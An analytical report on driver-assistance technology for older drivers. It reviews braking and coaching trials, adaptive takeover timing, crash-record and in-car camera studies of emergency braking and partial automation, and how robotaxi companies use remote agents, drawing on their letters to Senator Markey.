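Drivers may dislike a car that slows down when they see no reason to. Older participants whose car braked for them felt more interrupted than those who received only warnings, although most people in both groups rated the help as useful and satisfying. Fourteen of the 18 older drivers pressed the accelerator after the braking had ended, which implies that the other four pressed it during the braking, when the pedal had no effect.

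Disabling the accelerator lets the car overrule the driver in such a conflict. That is reasonable if the car is right about the junction, but it could frighten a driver who has a lorry close behind her. The trial provides little evidence about people who really object, because Saito and colleagues excluded eight drivers, four of them older, who never lifted their foot from the accelerator near the junction. The exclusion made sense because they wanted to study people who meant to slow down, and they acknowledge that acceptance among drivers with other intentions needs more data.

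Other drivers may leave too much to the car. Among the younger drivers, 14 of 18 used the brake when driving without help, but only five of 15 did when the car braked for them. Among the older drivers, 18 of 20 used it without help and 12 of 18 with help, a difference that could be chance. Letting the car brake does no harm while the system works, but the car slows only at junctions that someone has marked on its map, and a driver used to the help may arrive too fast at one that nobody has marked. The experiments on carry-over after lane-keeping make this plausible. Three-quarters of an hour is too short to test it, and the team says researchers still need to study how drivers adapt over a long period.

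### Coaching the driver

A coaching agent, which may be a voice, an animated figure or a small robot on the dashboard, leaves all the driving to the person. Nagoya University has developed one with Toyota. Their joint research began in April 2013, according to Toyota's *Co-creation research regarding aging drivers with the Mobility Innovation Center* (2022). The wider Nagoya project aims to maintain essential driving ability through training and to fit driving support to the individual (Kanamori, 2015).

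*Effect of Driving Behavior Improvement by Driving-Support and Feedback-Support of Driver-Agent* (Fujikake, Tanaka and colleagues, 2019) compared spoken advice from a robot during a simulated drive, a video review of unsafe moments afterwards, and both together. Driving improved most with both, and participants also preferred that version. The combination makes sense because a driver approaching a junction can use advice right away, but has no time to think about why she needed it until she watches the video.

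The team then tested the agent on public roads with elderly and younger drivers. *Analysis of Distraction and Driving Behavior Improvement Using a Driving Support Agent* (2020) reports that the agent did not distract them and could improve their driving. *Change of Driving Behavior and Self-Awareness by Continuous Use* (Tanaka, Fujikake and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which people used the agent in their own cars for three months. Both their driving and how they saw their own driving changed.

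Honda has tried a cheaper method, a phone app that shows older drivers their own unsafe driving. In *Promoting Safe Driving Awareness in Elderly Drivers through Mobile App Feedback*, Kumagai, Kimura and colleagues followed 19 people who used the app for a month and found significantly fewer unsafe acts than before. The feedback may have caused the drop, but people also tend to drive more carefully when they know they are being recorded, and that effect may fade. The trial counted unsafe acts rather than crashes, which 19 people would almost never have in a month.

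Researchers are also studying how to help older drivers remember advice, although a driver who remembers it may not apply it at a junction. *Learning Effect on the Elderly of Robots Teaching Driving Behavior* (Jimenez, Sugita and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot was more memorable to older people when it used a coaching method called GROW than when it taught conventionally.

Coaching suits drivers who have fallen into the habit of not looking twice. It keeps them in practice, and if the robot breaks down, they lose only its reminders. But advice will not restore a driver's processing speed, and a driver with dementia may not remember last week's review. Drivers with these impairments would need a system that intervenes, like Toyota's Guardian, though Toyota's reconstruction of a motorway crash does not show how older drivers would respond to Guardian.

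### Fitting the takeover time to the driver

A Level 3 car could also issue its takeover request earlier for drivers who respond more slowly. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to estimate how much time each person should get. They tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a driving simulator at Delft. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h towards a crash scene and issued the request when it was seven seconds away. Each person did this nine times, with varying traffic and memory tasks, and said after each takeover how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

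Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 seconds, if the predicted time is three seconds or less

time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 seconds, if it is longer

The rule would give 8.35 seconds to a driver who needs two seconds to take over, and 10.3 seconds to one who needs five. On average, its times missed what people had asked for by 13 per cent less than a fixed seven seconds did.

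This is a modest gain over a weak baseline. Most people wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of 8.5 seconds might have done about as well. The rule also gives some slower drivers less time when it should give them more. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A designer could smooth out this drop.

Liang and colleagues also found that people who had five or six seconds left after resuming control took over best. Everyone had started with seven seconds, so these people had responded within about two. They may have done well because they were quick or because the situation was easy, so giving a slow driver six spare seconds might not make her take over as well.

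No participant drove with an adjusted budget, and the study reports no separate result for older people. It measured what drivers wanted, which may differ from what they need, especially if they overrate themselves. A budget based only on the driver would also leave out road conditions. Heavier traffic made takeovers worse in Delft, and in the experiment by Azimi and colleagues, the type of hazard affected takeovers more than the driver's side task did. A pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash scene.

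### Measuring decline from everyday driving

A car has to detect that the driver's ability has fallen to raise its assistance at the right time. IEEE's *agetech supporting safe driving for older adults* describes a proposal to use driver assistance systems to detect this decline as well as to help with driving. Many of the sensors are already in the car. Comparing a person's driving fairly over time is difficult, because a driver who starts to avoid the rush hour will brake hard less often even if her reactions are getting worse.

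The car therefore needs to compare similar situations. Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues studied the everyday driving of 19 older people and found that head movements were most strongly linked to risky behaviour at junctions with poor visibility and light traffic. One plausible reason is that heavy traffic forces everyone to stop and look, whereas on a quiet street drivers decide for themselves whether to do so.

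The car can then compare her with her own past:

change score = (recent average − earlier average) ÷ usual variation from month to month

As an invented example, suppose her average head turn at such junctions used to be 40 degrees, usually varying by four degrees from month to month, and has now fallen to 30. Her score is −2.5, which is unlikely to be chance, but the cause could still be a stiff neck, a new route or someone else driving the car.

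A car's help can hide a driver's decline, so the car could measure what the driver does before the help begins. In the Koganei trial, six of the 18 older drivers whose car braked for them had already lifted their foot from the accelerator when the braking started. A car could record whether its driver does this at every blind junction for years, however much it helped afterwards.

Even a good test produces many false alarms when most people are well. Take 1,000 older drivers, of whom 50 have declined enough to need more help, and a test that detects 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the others. All these figures are invented:

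| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs more help | 40 | 10 |
| Does not need it | 95 | 855 |

Seventy per cent of the alarms are false. Repeated testing also increases a healthy driver's chance of getting a false alarm. If a car checked her every week, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, she would have about a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

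How much this matters depends on what the alarm leads to. If it only turns on a reminder, the healthy driver is mildly annoyed. If it costs her the car, she may lose her independence for nothing. A missed decline can cost lives, including other people's. If the costs could be put on one scale, the car should add help when:

probability of decline > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed decline)

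Help should start when the probability of decline reaches 10 per cent if missing a decline is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or 50 per cent if the two are equally bad. The relative harm of these errors differs between interventions, which range from a reminder to a licence review, so using a single threshold for all of them would be a mistake.

### Who would agree to it, and for how long

None of these trials raised the level of assistance as a driver's ability fell, and the longest lasted three months. Arakawa, Miyauchi and Takada (2024), in *Analysis on long-term changes of driving behavior by elderly driver*, wrote that no earlier study had quantified long-term change in driving behaviour. In a trial lasting years, the people who decline fastest would stop driving and drop out, which would make the system look better than it is unless researchers kept counting them in the results.

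Arakawa and colleagues suggest that such measurements could help decide when an elderly driver should give up her licence. That may be a sensible use, but it also gives drivers a strong reason to refuse to be measured. A woman who expects the car to report her will cover the camera or keep her old car, and then she gets neither the measurement nor the help. She might agree more readily if the data stayed in the car unless she chose to share it, but a dangerous driver could then keep a bad result to herself.

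Deciding who sets the thresholds is just as difficult. A carmaker has the data but may want to sell upgrades or avoid complaints. A doctor can recognise illness but rarely sees the patient drive. The driver knows what she values but may lose the ability to notice her own decline.

One compromise is to ask the driver for her consent early. At 73, while she is well, she could agree to start with reminders and add automatic braking at blind junctions later. The car would announce each increase and let her try it before it became permanent. But at 80, with early dementia, when the agreement matters most, she may insist that she never wanted the car to brake for her. Her daughter would then have to decide whether the earlier agreement still counts.

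In Koganei, the car's braking slowed drivers in their twenties even more than it slowed drivers in their seventies. A carmaker could therefore supply it to everyone from the start, without first establishing that anyone's driving skill had declined.

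## Crash records and observation of drivers on real roads

Researchers can test whether an assistance system prevents crashes by comparing the crash records of cars with and without it. These records cover millions of cars but rarely show what the driver was doing. Studies that put cameras in ordinary cars can observe the driver's hands and eyes, but these studies include too few people to record many crashes. For older drivers, most crash evidence concerns automatic emergency braking, while most camera studies concern partial automation.

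### A Japanese result that favours older drivers

A Japanese study found that cars with automatic emergency braking had no lower accident risk overall than cars without it. Among drivers aged 70 or over, however, the risk was about two thirds lower with the system. The study concluded that emergency braking works for the drivers who need the most help.

Such comparisons are difficult because researchers seldom know how far each group of cars travels. The study draws on a method that the economists Levitt and Porter published in 2001 to estimate how dangerous drunk drivers are. It needs only the numbers of two-car crashes, and it assumes that cars with and without the system meet at random. If θ is the risk that a car with the system causes a crash, divided by the same risk for a car without it, then:

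(crashes between one car of each kind)² ÷ (crashes between two cars with it × crashes between two cars without it) = θ + 2 + 1/θ

The result is 4 if the two kinds of car are equally risky, and about 5.3 if cars with the system have either a third or three times the risk of the other kind. Researchers therefore need other information to tell which kind is safer.

This method accounts for distance travelled but not for who buys the system. Suppose automatic braking has no effect, but healthy, careful 75-year-olds buy newer cars that have it. If they have three crashes per 1,000 drivers a year and other people their age have nine, the cars with automatic braking will look two thirds safer. Selection could also hide a real benefit, for instance if people who know they drive badly are more likely to buy the system.

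A two-thirds reduction is also larger than emergency braking could easily produce, because the system mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead. In slides for insurance professionals, Wakeman (2025) put these front-to-rear crashes at 43 per cent of claims, and the reduction in them from emergency braking at 50 per cent. At those rates, emergency braking would prevent about a fifth of claims, and even a perfect system would prevent only 43 per cent. Japan's mix of crashes may differ, but selection probably accounts for part of the benefit the study found.

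### Larger American studies show the opposite pattern

PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, has much more data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment lists for 98 million cars with police crash reports from 16 states. Emergency braking can keep a car from hitting the one ahead but does little to stop other drivers hitting it from behind. PARTS therefore used the number of times a car was struck from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road:

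reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, cars with braking) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, cars without braking)

Cars with emergency braking struck the car ahead 115,248 times, and other drivers struck them from behind 364,432 times. For cars without it, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350. The ratio of the first count to the second was 58 per cent lower for cars with emergency braking. After adjusting for differences in drivers, roads, weather and the age of the cars, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49 per cent. This method overstates the benefit if sudden automatic braking makes other drivers more likely to hit the car from behind.

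The reduction was smaller for drivers aged 65 to 74 and for those over 75. Age may not fully explain this, because PARTS examined each factor separately. It also found smaller reductions at junctions and on roads with speed limits below 35 mph, which older people who drive mainly on local streets often encounter.

A second analysis, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), counted how many crashes of each severity the braking prevented or made less severe. The braking cut front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55 per cent, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 42 per cent. For injury crashes, PARTS did not detect a difference in benefit by the driver's age, though its test was designed to avoid false positives and could have missed a real difference. The benefit was smaller when someone over 65 was in the car,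 possibly because older people are frailer.

Insurance records also show a smaller benefit for older drivers. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which American insurers fund, compared claims for cars with and without crash-avoidance features. HLDI's *Impact of Subaru collision avoidance features on insurance losses* (2019) covers EyeSight, a package of emergency braking, lane warnings and adaptive cruise control. Claims Journal's *Advanced Safety Equipment Slashes Young Driver Claim Rates More Than Half* (2021) reports HLDI's results for a similar Kia package.

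| Change in number of claims | Under 25 | 25 to 64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kia, damage to other people's property | −57% | −41% | −31% |
| Subaru, damage to other people's property | −21% | −19% | −6% |
| Subaru, injuries to other people | −29% | −31% | −13% |

For Subaru drivers aged 65 and over, claims for damage to their own cars rose by 1.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. The age groups are also imprecise, because insurers record the "rated driver", the person they expect to cost them most, who may not have been driving. If this mixes up the ages, the true differences between the groups may be larger than the table shows. *Insurance data show bigger benefits for young drivers from crash avoidance tech* (2021), from HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports a broadly similar pattern for Honda, although some of the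 age results were not statistically significant.

A newer HLDI study of Mazda models from 2015 to 2023 found that benefits grew as carmakers bundled and updated their systems, according to Claims Journal (2026), but that finding is not broken down by age. PARTS also found that emergency braking had improved, reducing front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in cars from 2021 to 2023.

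### Why the benefit is smaller, and why it may still matter more

Front-to-rear crashes are more common among younger drivers, so a system that prevents them removes a larger share of young drivers' claims. According to IIHS's *Older drivers*, crashes between vehicles at junctions made up 39 per cent of the fatal crashes involving drivers aged 80 and over in 2023, compared with 21 per cent for drivers aged 16 to 59. In serious crashes, the most common error among drivers aged 70 and over was failing to look properly, which includes looking without seeing.

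Emergency braking needs to work at junctions to prevent more of these crashes. Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026 that the motoring organisation AAA had tested four 2026-model cars and found gaps in how well their braking prevented junction crashes. A car crossing from the side may enter the sensors' view only a moment before impact, which leaves much less time to brake than when approaching a queue of traffic.

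A smaller percentage reduction in crashes can prevent more harm than a larger one if each crash is more likely to cause injury. Suppose older and younger drivers have the same number of front-to-rear crashes, but each crash is three times as likely to injure the older driver. If the system prevents 30 per cent of the older group's crashes and 50 per cent of the younger group's, it prevents nearly twice as many injuries among the older drivers (0.30 × 3 = 0.90, against 0.50). These numbers are invented, but they show why the 78-year-old woman should not turn down emergency braking because young drivers appear to gain more from it.

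Blind-spot systems may suit older drivers particularly well, though the evidence is mixed. In HLDI's studies of the Honda Accord, the LaneWatch blind-spot system helped the oldest drivers most, while the forward collision system helped the youngest most. Older drivers' stiff necks could explain the LaneWatch result, since they make it harder to look over the shoulder. But Subaru's system for detecting vehicles behind and beside the car helped younger drivers more.

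Braking for pedestrians and cyclists has a weaker record so far. PARTS found a 9 per cent reduction in crashes with them (uncertainty range 3 to 14 per cent) and no detectable difference by age.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

Pedal-error control is designed for drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake. If sensors detect a wall or vehicle close to the car and the driver presses the accelerator hard, the system cuts the power or brakes. Ordinary emergency braking may not correct this mistake, because many systems treat firm pressure on the accelerator as a deliberate override.

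The PARTS results can't show whether pedal-error control works. PARTS studied cars that ran into the vehicle ahead, hit pedestrians or cyclists, or left the road, but a driver who presses the wrong pedal may be in a car park and hit a shop window. Police reports also miss many minor collisions.

A trial of the system would have to be very large. If one older driver in 2,000 had a pedal-error crash each year, 10,000 drivers without the system would have about five such crashes a year. If the system halved the risk, another 10,000 drivers with it would have two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Insurers could pool claims from many more cars, but they would need to know who was driving and to separate low-speed collisions with walls and parked vehicles from other claims.

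### Partial automation in crash records

PARTS provides some indirect evidence about partial automation. Lane keeping nudges the car back only when it drifts, whereas lane centring, which Level 2 cars use, steers continuously. Cars with lane keeping but no lane centring had 5 per cent fewer single-car crashes in which the car left the road, and cars with both had 4 per cent fewer. Adding continuous steering had no detectable extra benefit, and PARTS found no difference by age for either combination.

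PARTS had data only on which equipment the factory had installed, not on whether the driver had switched it on. This matters less for the emergency braking results, because emergency braking is usually on. Wakeman reports that observers found front crash prevention switched on in an average of 93 per cent of the cars they checked at dealerships, in both 2018 and 2024. Drivers use lane centring only on some roads, so it may have been off in many of the recorded crashes. The lane centring result could therefore hide either a benefit or a harm while the system is steering.

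A fair comparison of crash rates with the system on and off has to cover the same kinds of road, traffic and weather. Suppose a driver has one crash per million kilometres on motorways and four in town, and uses partial automation whenever she is on a motorway but never in town. Her crash rate will be four times as high with the system off, even if the system makes no difference to her safety.

IIHS wrote in 2020 that adaptive cruise control might have safety benefits beyond those of emergency braking, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, write that crash-record studies are only beginning to measure the safety effects of Level 2 systems.

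### Filming owners and borrowers

Since crash records contain so little about supervision, researchers have filmed people using partial automation in everyday traffic. AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) describes a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute analysis of two groups of drivers around Washington, D.C. In one group, researchers filmed 30 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance for about a year each. In the other, 120 people borrowed such a car for four weeks.

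When the owners used both systems together, their odds of doing something else that needed their eyes or hands were 80 per cent higher than when they drove manually. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean they did it 80 per cent more often. If a driver did such things in 20 per cent of the video samples while driving manually (an invented figure), she would do them in about 31 per cent while using both systems. The owners also looked away from the road more often and for longer when using both systems.

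The borrowers, by contrast, were more likely to look away or do something else when they drove manually. Virginia Tech's researchers suggest that new users are still testing the systems and don't yet trust them, while experienced owners have come to rely on them. That may be right, but the study did not follow borrowers until they became experienced. Owners had chosen to buy the technology, and borrowers had received detailed training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

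Looking away did not clearly lead to danger. The researchers identified safety-critical events from video and data on the cars' movements. After adjusting for how much each system was used, they found no significant difference in the owners' rate of events with automation on or off. The borrowers had a higher rate with automation on, although they were less distracted then. They may have been testing the system's limits, and they had only 54 events in total. Doing something else while driving did not significantly affect the rate in either group.

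The results for speeding and drowsiness were also mixed. Owners sped in 11 per cent of the samples with both systems on and 17.5 per cent with them off, while borrowers sped slightly more with the systems on. Borrowers showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4 per cent of samples with automation and 3.4 per cent without. That difference may matter more than the phone use for a 78-year-old who tires on long journeys.

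### A month with the same car

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' behaviour changes over four weeks. In their first study, they lent cars to 20 volunteers. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. IIHS later corrected errors in the coding of the Volvo videos. The revised analysis covers only the ten Volvo drivers, because the Range Rover videos had not gone through the same checks.

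According to the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), these ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Taking both hands off may still have been rare after a month if it was very rare at the start, and a follow-up with the same model of car suggests that it was still rare.

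That follow-up, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), examined 29 drivers in three groups, counting only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads. Drivers in every group had both hands off the wheel for less than 1 per cent of the time, averaged over manual and assisted driving. Activities that needed their eyes or hands, such as holding a phone, eating or using the car's screen, took up 13 per cent of the time in the first group, 12 per cent in the second and 23 per cent in the third.

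Drivers in the first two groups became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. Those in the third were highly distracted from the start. Their training had been different, with a researcher demonstrating the systems and emphasising their benefits before letting them drive. Volvo had also updated the software between groups, and the third group's cars could keep steering in more places than the first group's. The study can't separate the effects of the training and software from ordinary differences between people.

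The third group's cars also had stronger warnings. If the driver took her hands off the wheel for too long, a symbol changed from amber to red and the tones became more urgent. This group was still the most distracted. The stronger warnings probably did not cause the distraction, but they could not detect most of it, because the sensor measured the turning force on the wheel rather than where the driver was looking. A driver can keep one hand on the wheel and read a message on a phone in the other. She may also learn to touch the wheel when the warning appears and then go back to her phone. A camera that tracks her gaze would catch more of this, but it could not show whether she understood what she saw.

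### Takeovers without a request

Wang and Zhou studied how drivers take back control in ordinary traffic. Their collection contains 16,446 20-second video clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Some cars used their factory systems, and others used openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add. The main analysis covers 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was following a lane or another vehicle, and excludes those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

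In 66 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. Without a takeover request, her decision to act may depend on looming, the rate at which the car ahead seems to grow as she approaches it:

looming = closing speed ÷ remaining distance

At a distance of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres a second, looming (closing speed divided by the gap) is 0.25 per second and a collision is four seconds away. If the woman of 78 needs an extra second to recognise the danger, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and the time to three seconds. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven just before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when looming was higher than the model predicted.

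Danger often increased briefly after the driver took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Among drivers who braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Some further closing is unavoidable because brakes take time to slow a car, so the increase in danger does not prove that the drivers responded badly. But it suggests that emergency braking should remain ready to act after a handover, when a driver who reacts slowly has the least time to spare.

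The clips contain only takeovers that happened, so they leave out drivers who should have intervened but did not notice the danger. That failure matters most for someone who processes information slowly. People who add driving software to their own cars are also probably more interested in the technology than most owners.

### What is missing for older owners

None of these camera studies was designed to compare older and younger users of partial automation. The three Volvo groups had average ages of 47, 47 and 42, and probably included few people over 70. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether older owners trust the system too much, switch it off or use it only on familiar roads.

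If older people look away less but are worse at taking over, as in the Coventry simulator experiment, a camera study that measured only glances would make them seem safer than they are. Researchers would also have to record what happened when a driver needed to intervene. With 30 older owners, even a year of filming might capture only a few dangerous moments.

The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. It comes from hundreds of thousands of crashes and includes drivers over 75, though they benefit less than younger drivers. The evidence on supervision comes from a few hundred people, mostly of unknown or middle age, and much of it suggests that attention weakens with use. The 78-year-old woman can use emergency braking without having to supervise automated steering, because a car that has both does not require her to turn the steering on. In the Subarus that HLDI studied, for example,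 the collision warning stays active when the driver turns adaptive cruise control off.

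## Remote supervisors: workload studies and company figures

The 78-year-old woman does not have to supervise a Level 4 robotaxi, but the car may still need help from a remote agent she never sees. The agent works in an office, perhaps in another country, and first sees the street when the car requests help. Like a driver who receives a takeover request, the agent has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene quickly. But the agent seldom has to steer, and the car can usually wait for a response.

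Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies that run driverless vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, was one of the first to reply. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the company's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the inquiry's findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies were describing their own operations to a critic, and several withheld figures as trade secrets. Their letters are therefore better evidence of what remote staff are allowed to do than of how well they do it.

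### From the car's question to its next move

Waymo's letter describes a typical exchange in some detail:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question, sometimes even when it could confidently go on.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who is certified for that type of request.
3. The car remains in control and keeps working on the problem. According to Waymo, it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.
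4. If the question is still open, the agent looks at the scene and supplies a piece of information or suggests a path.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a question from any car in the fleet.

In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether the car is clean or whether somebody is still inside.

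Motional, a robotaxi company that uses the same principle, gives a slower example. Its car stops safely in a crowded pick-up area and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around the blockage.

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is stronger for some mistakes than for others. A car can detect a cyclist in the path an agent has drawn. But when it requests help because it can't interpret something, it has little to check the agent's answer against. This happened in Texas, where the Waymo car drove past a school bus after an agent wrongly answered "No".

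### Advising, driving and recovering the car

Six of the seven companies say that their remote staff only advise. The seventh, Tesla, also lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets an operator move a badly placed car at once instead of waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

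Advice and driving are less distinct than the letters suggest. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's operators can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards without taking over the driving.

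Waymo's Event Response Team deals with collisions, talks to the police and the passenger, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. Its members are senior agents, all based in the United States. A separate Rider Support team contacts passengers when the car detects that a trip has been interrupted. If the car can't go on, the team tells them to stay seated with their belts on, though they may get out if they choose. A 78-year-old woman may depend on that call more than a healthy 35-year-old who can walk the last kilometre home.

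Field staff handle problems that remote staff can't solve. Motional, for example, leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and sends somebody from nearby. If no field worker is close, the job may fall to the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what firefighters do when a driverless car blocks them. They first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone and ask it to move the car remotely. If that fails too, the company can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive the car away.

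The companies have in effect left some of their field work to people they do not pay. The city and Waymo both think this happens too often. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, officials said at a public hearing in March 2026 that removing the cars was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged the point.

### How often staff help

No company told Markey how often its staff intervene. His office takes this as a sign that the cars may be less autonomous than the companies claim. Waymo says the number of requests is misleading because its cars resolve most of them without help, and that requests per mile have fallen materially over time. The first point is reasonable, but it is also a reason to publish a better number, such as how many answers the cars used per thousand miles.

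Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6 per cent by 2026. The drop may reflect a large improvement, but a sharp rise in other kinds of request would also have lowered the share.

Waymo's staffing limits how much help its remote agents can give. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, which comes to 705,600 agent-minutes a week. Waymo provided about 400,000 paid trips a week when it wrote to Markey, so agents can have spent at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on the average trip. The true figure must be lower, because agents sometimes wait for work and also help cars that have no passenger. Agents therefore can't be secretly driving every car, but they could still help often, since an agent who needs ten seconds per question could answer ten in 1 minute 46 seconds.

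### Delay, training and hours

| Company | Remote driving | Driving licence | Shifts and breaks | One-way delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora (lorries) | No | US | 12 hours, three or four days in a row | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | US | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | US, except a few people with a disability | Not stated | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
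| Nuro | No | US | Not stated | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph | US, held for three years | 7½ hours at the desk plus an hour of breaks | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | US or Philippine, depending on where the agent works | About 9 hours; agents can log out when tired | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from the Philippines |
| Zoox | No | US | Regular breaks, length not stated | 333 ms at worst |

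The delay figures, some of which Markey's office obtained in later correspondence, cover only signal travel time, not the time a request waits in a queue or the time the agent spends thinking. The averages range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. According to research cited by Markey's office, a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time. The delay matters most for Tesla, because its operators can drive its cars remotely, but Tesla did not disclose its figure. Tesla says its software checks connection quality before an operator can drive.

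The same delay matters much less for advice. Signals take a tenth of a second longer each way between the car and Waymo's agents in the Philippines than between the car and those in Arizona and Michigan. This slightly lengthens an exchange that already takes several seconds, during which the car keeps avoiding collisions by itself. Markey's office argues that every millisecond may count when a car in danger needs guidance. But an agent needs at least a second or so to read a new scene and reply, so a car that relied on one to avoid a crash would be in trouble even with a delay of 150 milliseconds.

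His office has a better argument about local knowledge. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo trains them in American road rules, tests their English and reserves the most complex incidents for staff in the United States. A licence test covers both car handling and road rules, but an adviser needs only to know the rules. Motional makes the same distinction when it employs a few people who can't get a licence because of a physical disability. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. Error rates for each site could settle whether the Philippine agents know the rules as well as their American colleagues, but Waymo has not published them.

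Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, in the classroom, on a closed course and beside an experienced colleague. May Mobility begins with a "multi-day bootcamp" and simulations, then moves trainees to supervised work with real vehicles, at first away from public roads. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification at once and has to retrain. These requirements are much closer to those for airline pilots than to those for motorists.

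Several companies recruit people who used to drive. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, and Tesla looks for people with ride-hailing experience. But the job mainly requires taking in a crowded scene quickly, the ability that the 78-year-old woman is losing. A retired lorry driver might do it well despite a bad back, but might find it harder than driving on a familiar road if they process information slowly.

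The companies' rules on fatigue vary more than their training. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work 12-hour day or night shifts with lunch and further breaks of unstated length. Aurora's schedule may be less worrying than it looks if its staff answer only a few questions an hour, though long waits between questions would make it harder to stay alert. Waymo's overseas offices may have an advantage that Markey's office does not mention. When it is nine in the evening in Arizona, it is noon in Manila, so a person there can cover the American night on an ordinary day shift.

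### How many cars for each agent

Investors follow the number of cars per agent because it affects the cost of each ride. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine relaying an industry newsletter, gives 40 for the Chinese company WeRide in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and 20 for its competitor Pony. In Saudi Arabia, however, WeRide had one operator for every three cars. Waymo doesn't publish a ratio; the newsletter's figure of 43 comes from dividing the company's 3,000 cars by its 70 agents on duty.

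That division overstates how many cars an agent is helping, because some of the fleet is always off the road, charging, being cleaned or waiting for the evening. Waymo's cars drove a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour averaged over day and night. If they averaged 15 mph while driving (an invented figure), about 1,600 would have been moving at any moment, or 23 for each agent.

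The ratio also understates how many people the company must employ. Keeping 70 desks staffed all week takes 11,760 hours of work, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. By that count, Waymo had about ten cars for each agent on its payroll. WeRide's 40 could be cars per agent on duty, cars per agent employed, or something else, and the two companies' cars drive in different cities, so comparing it with Waymo's 43 doesn't show that the two systems are equally good.

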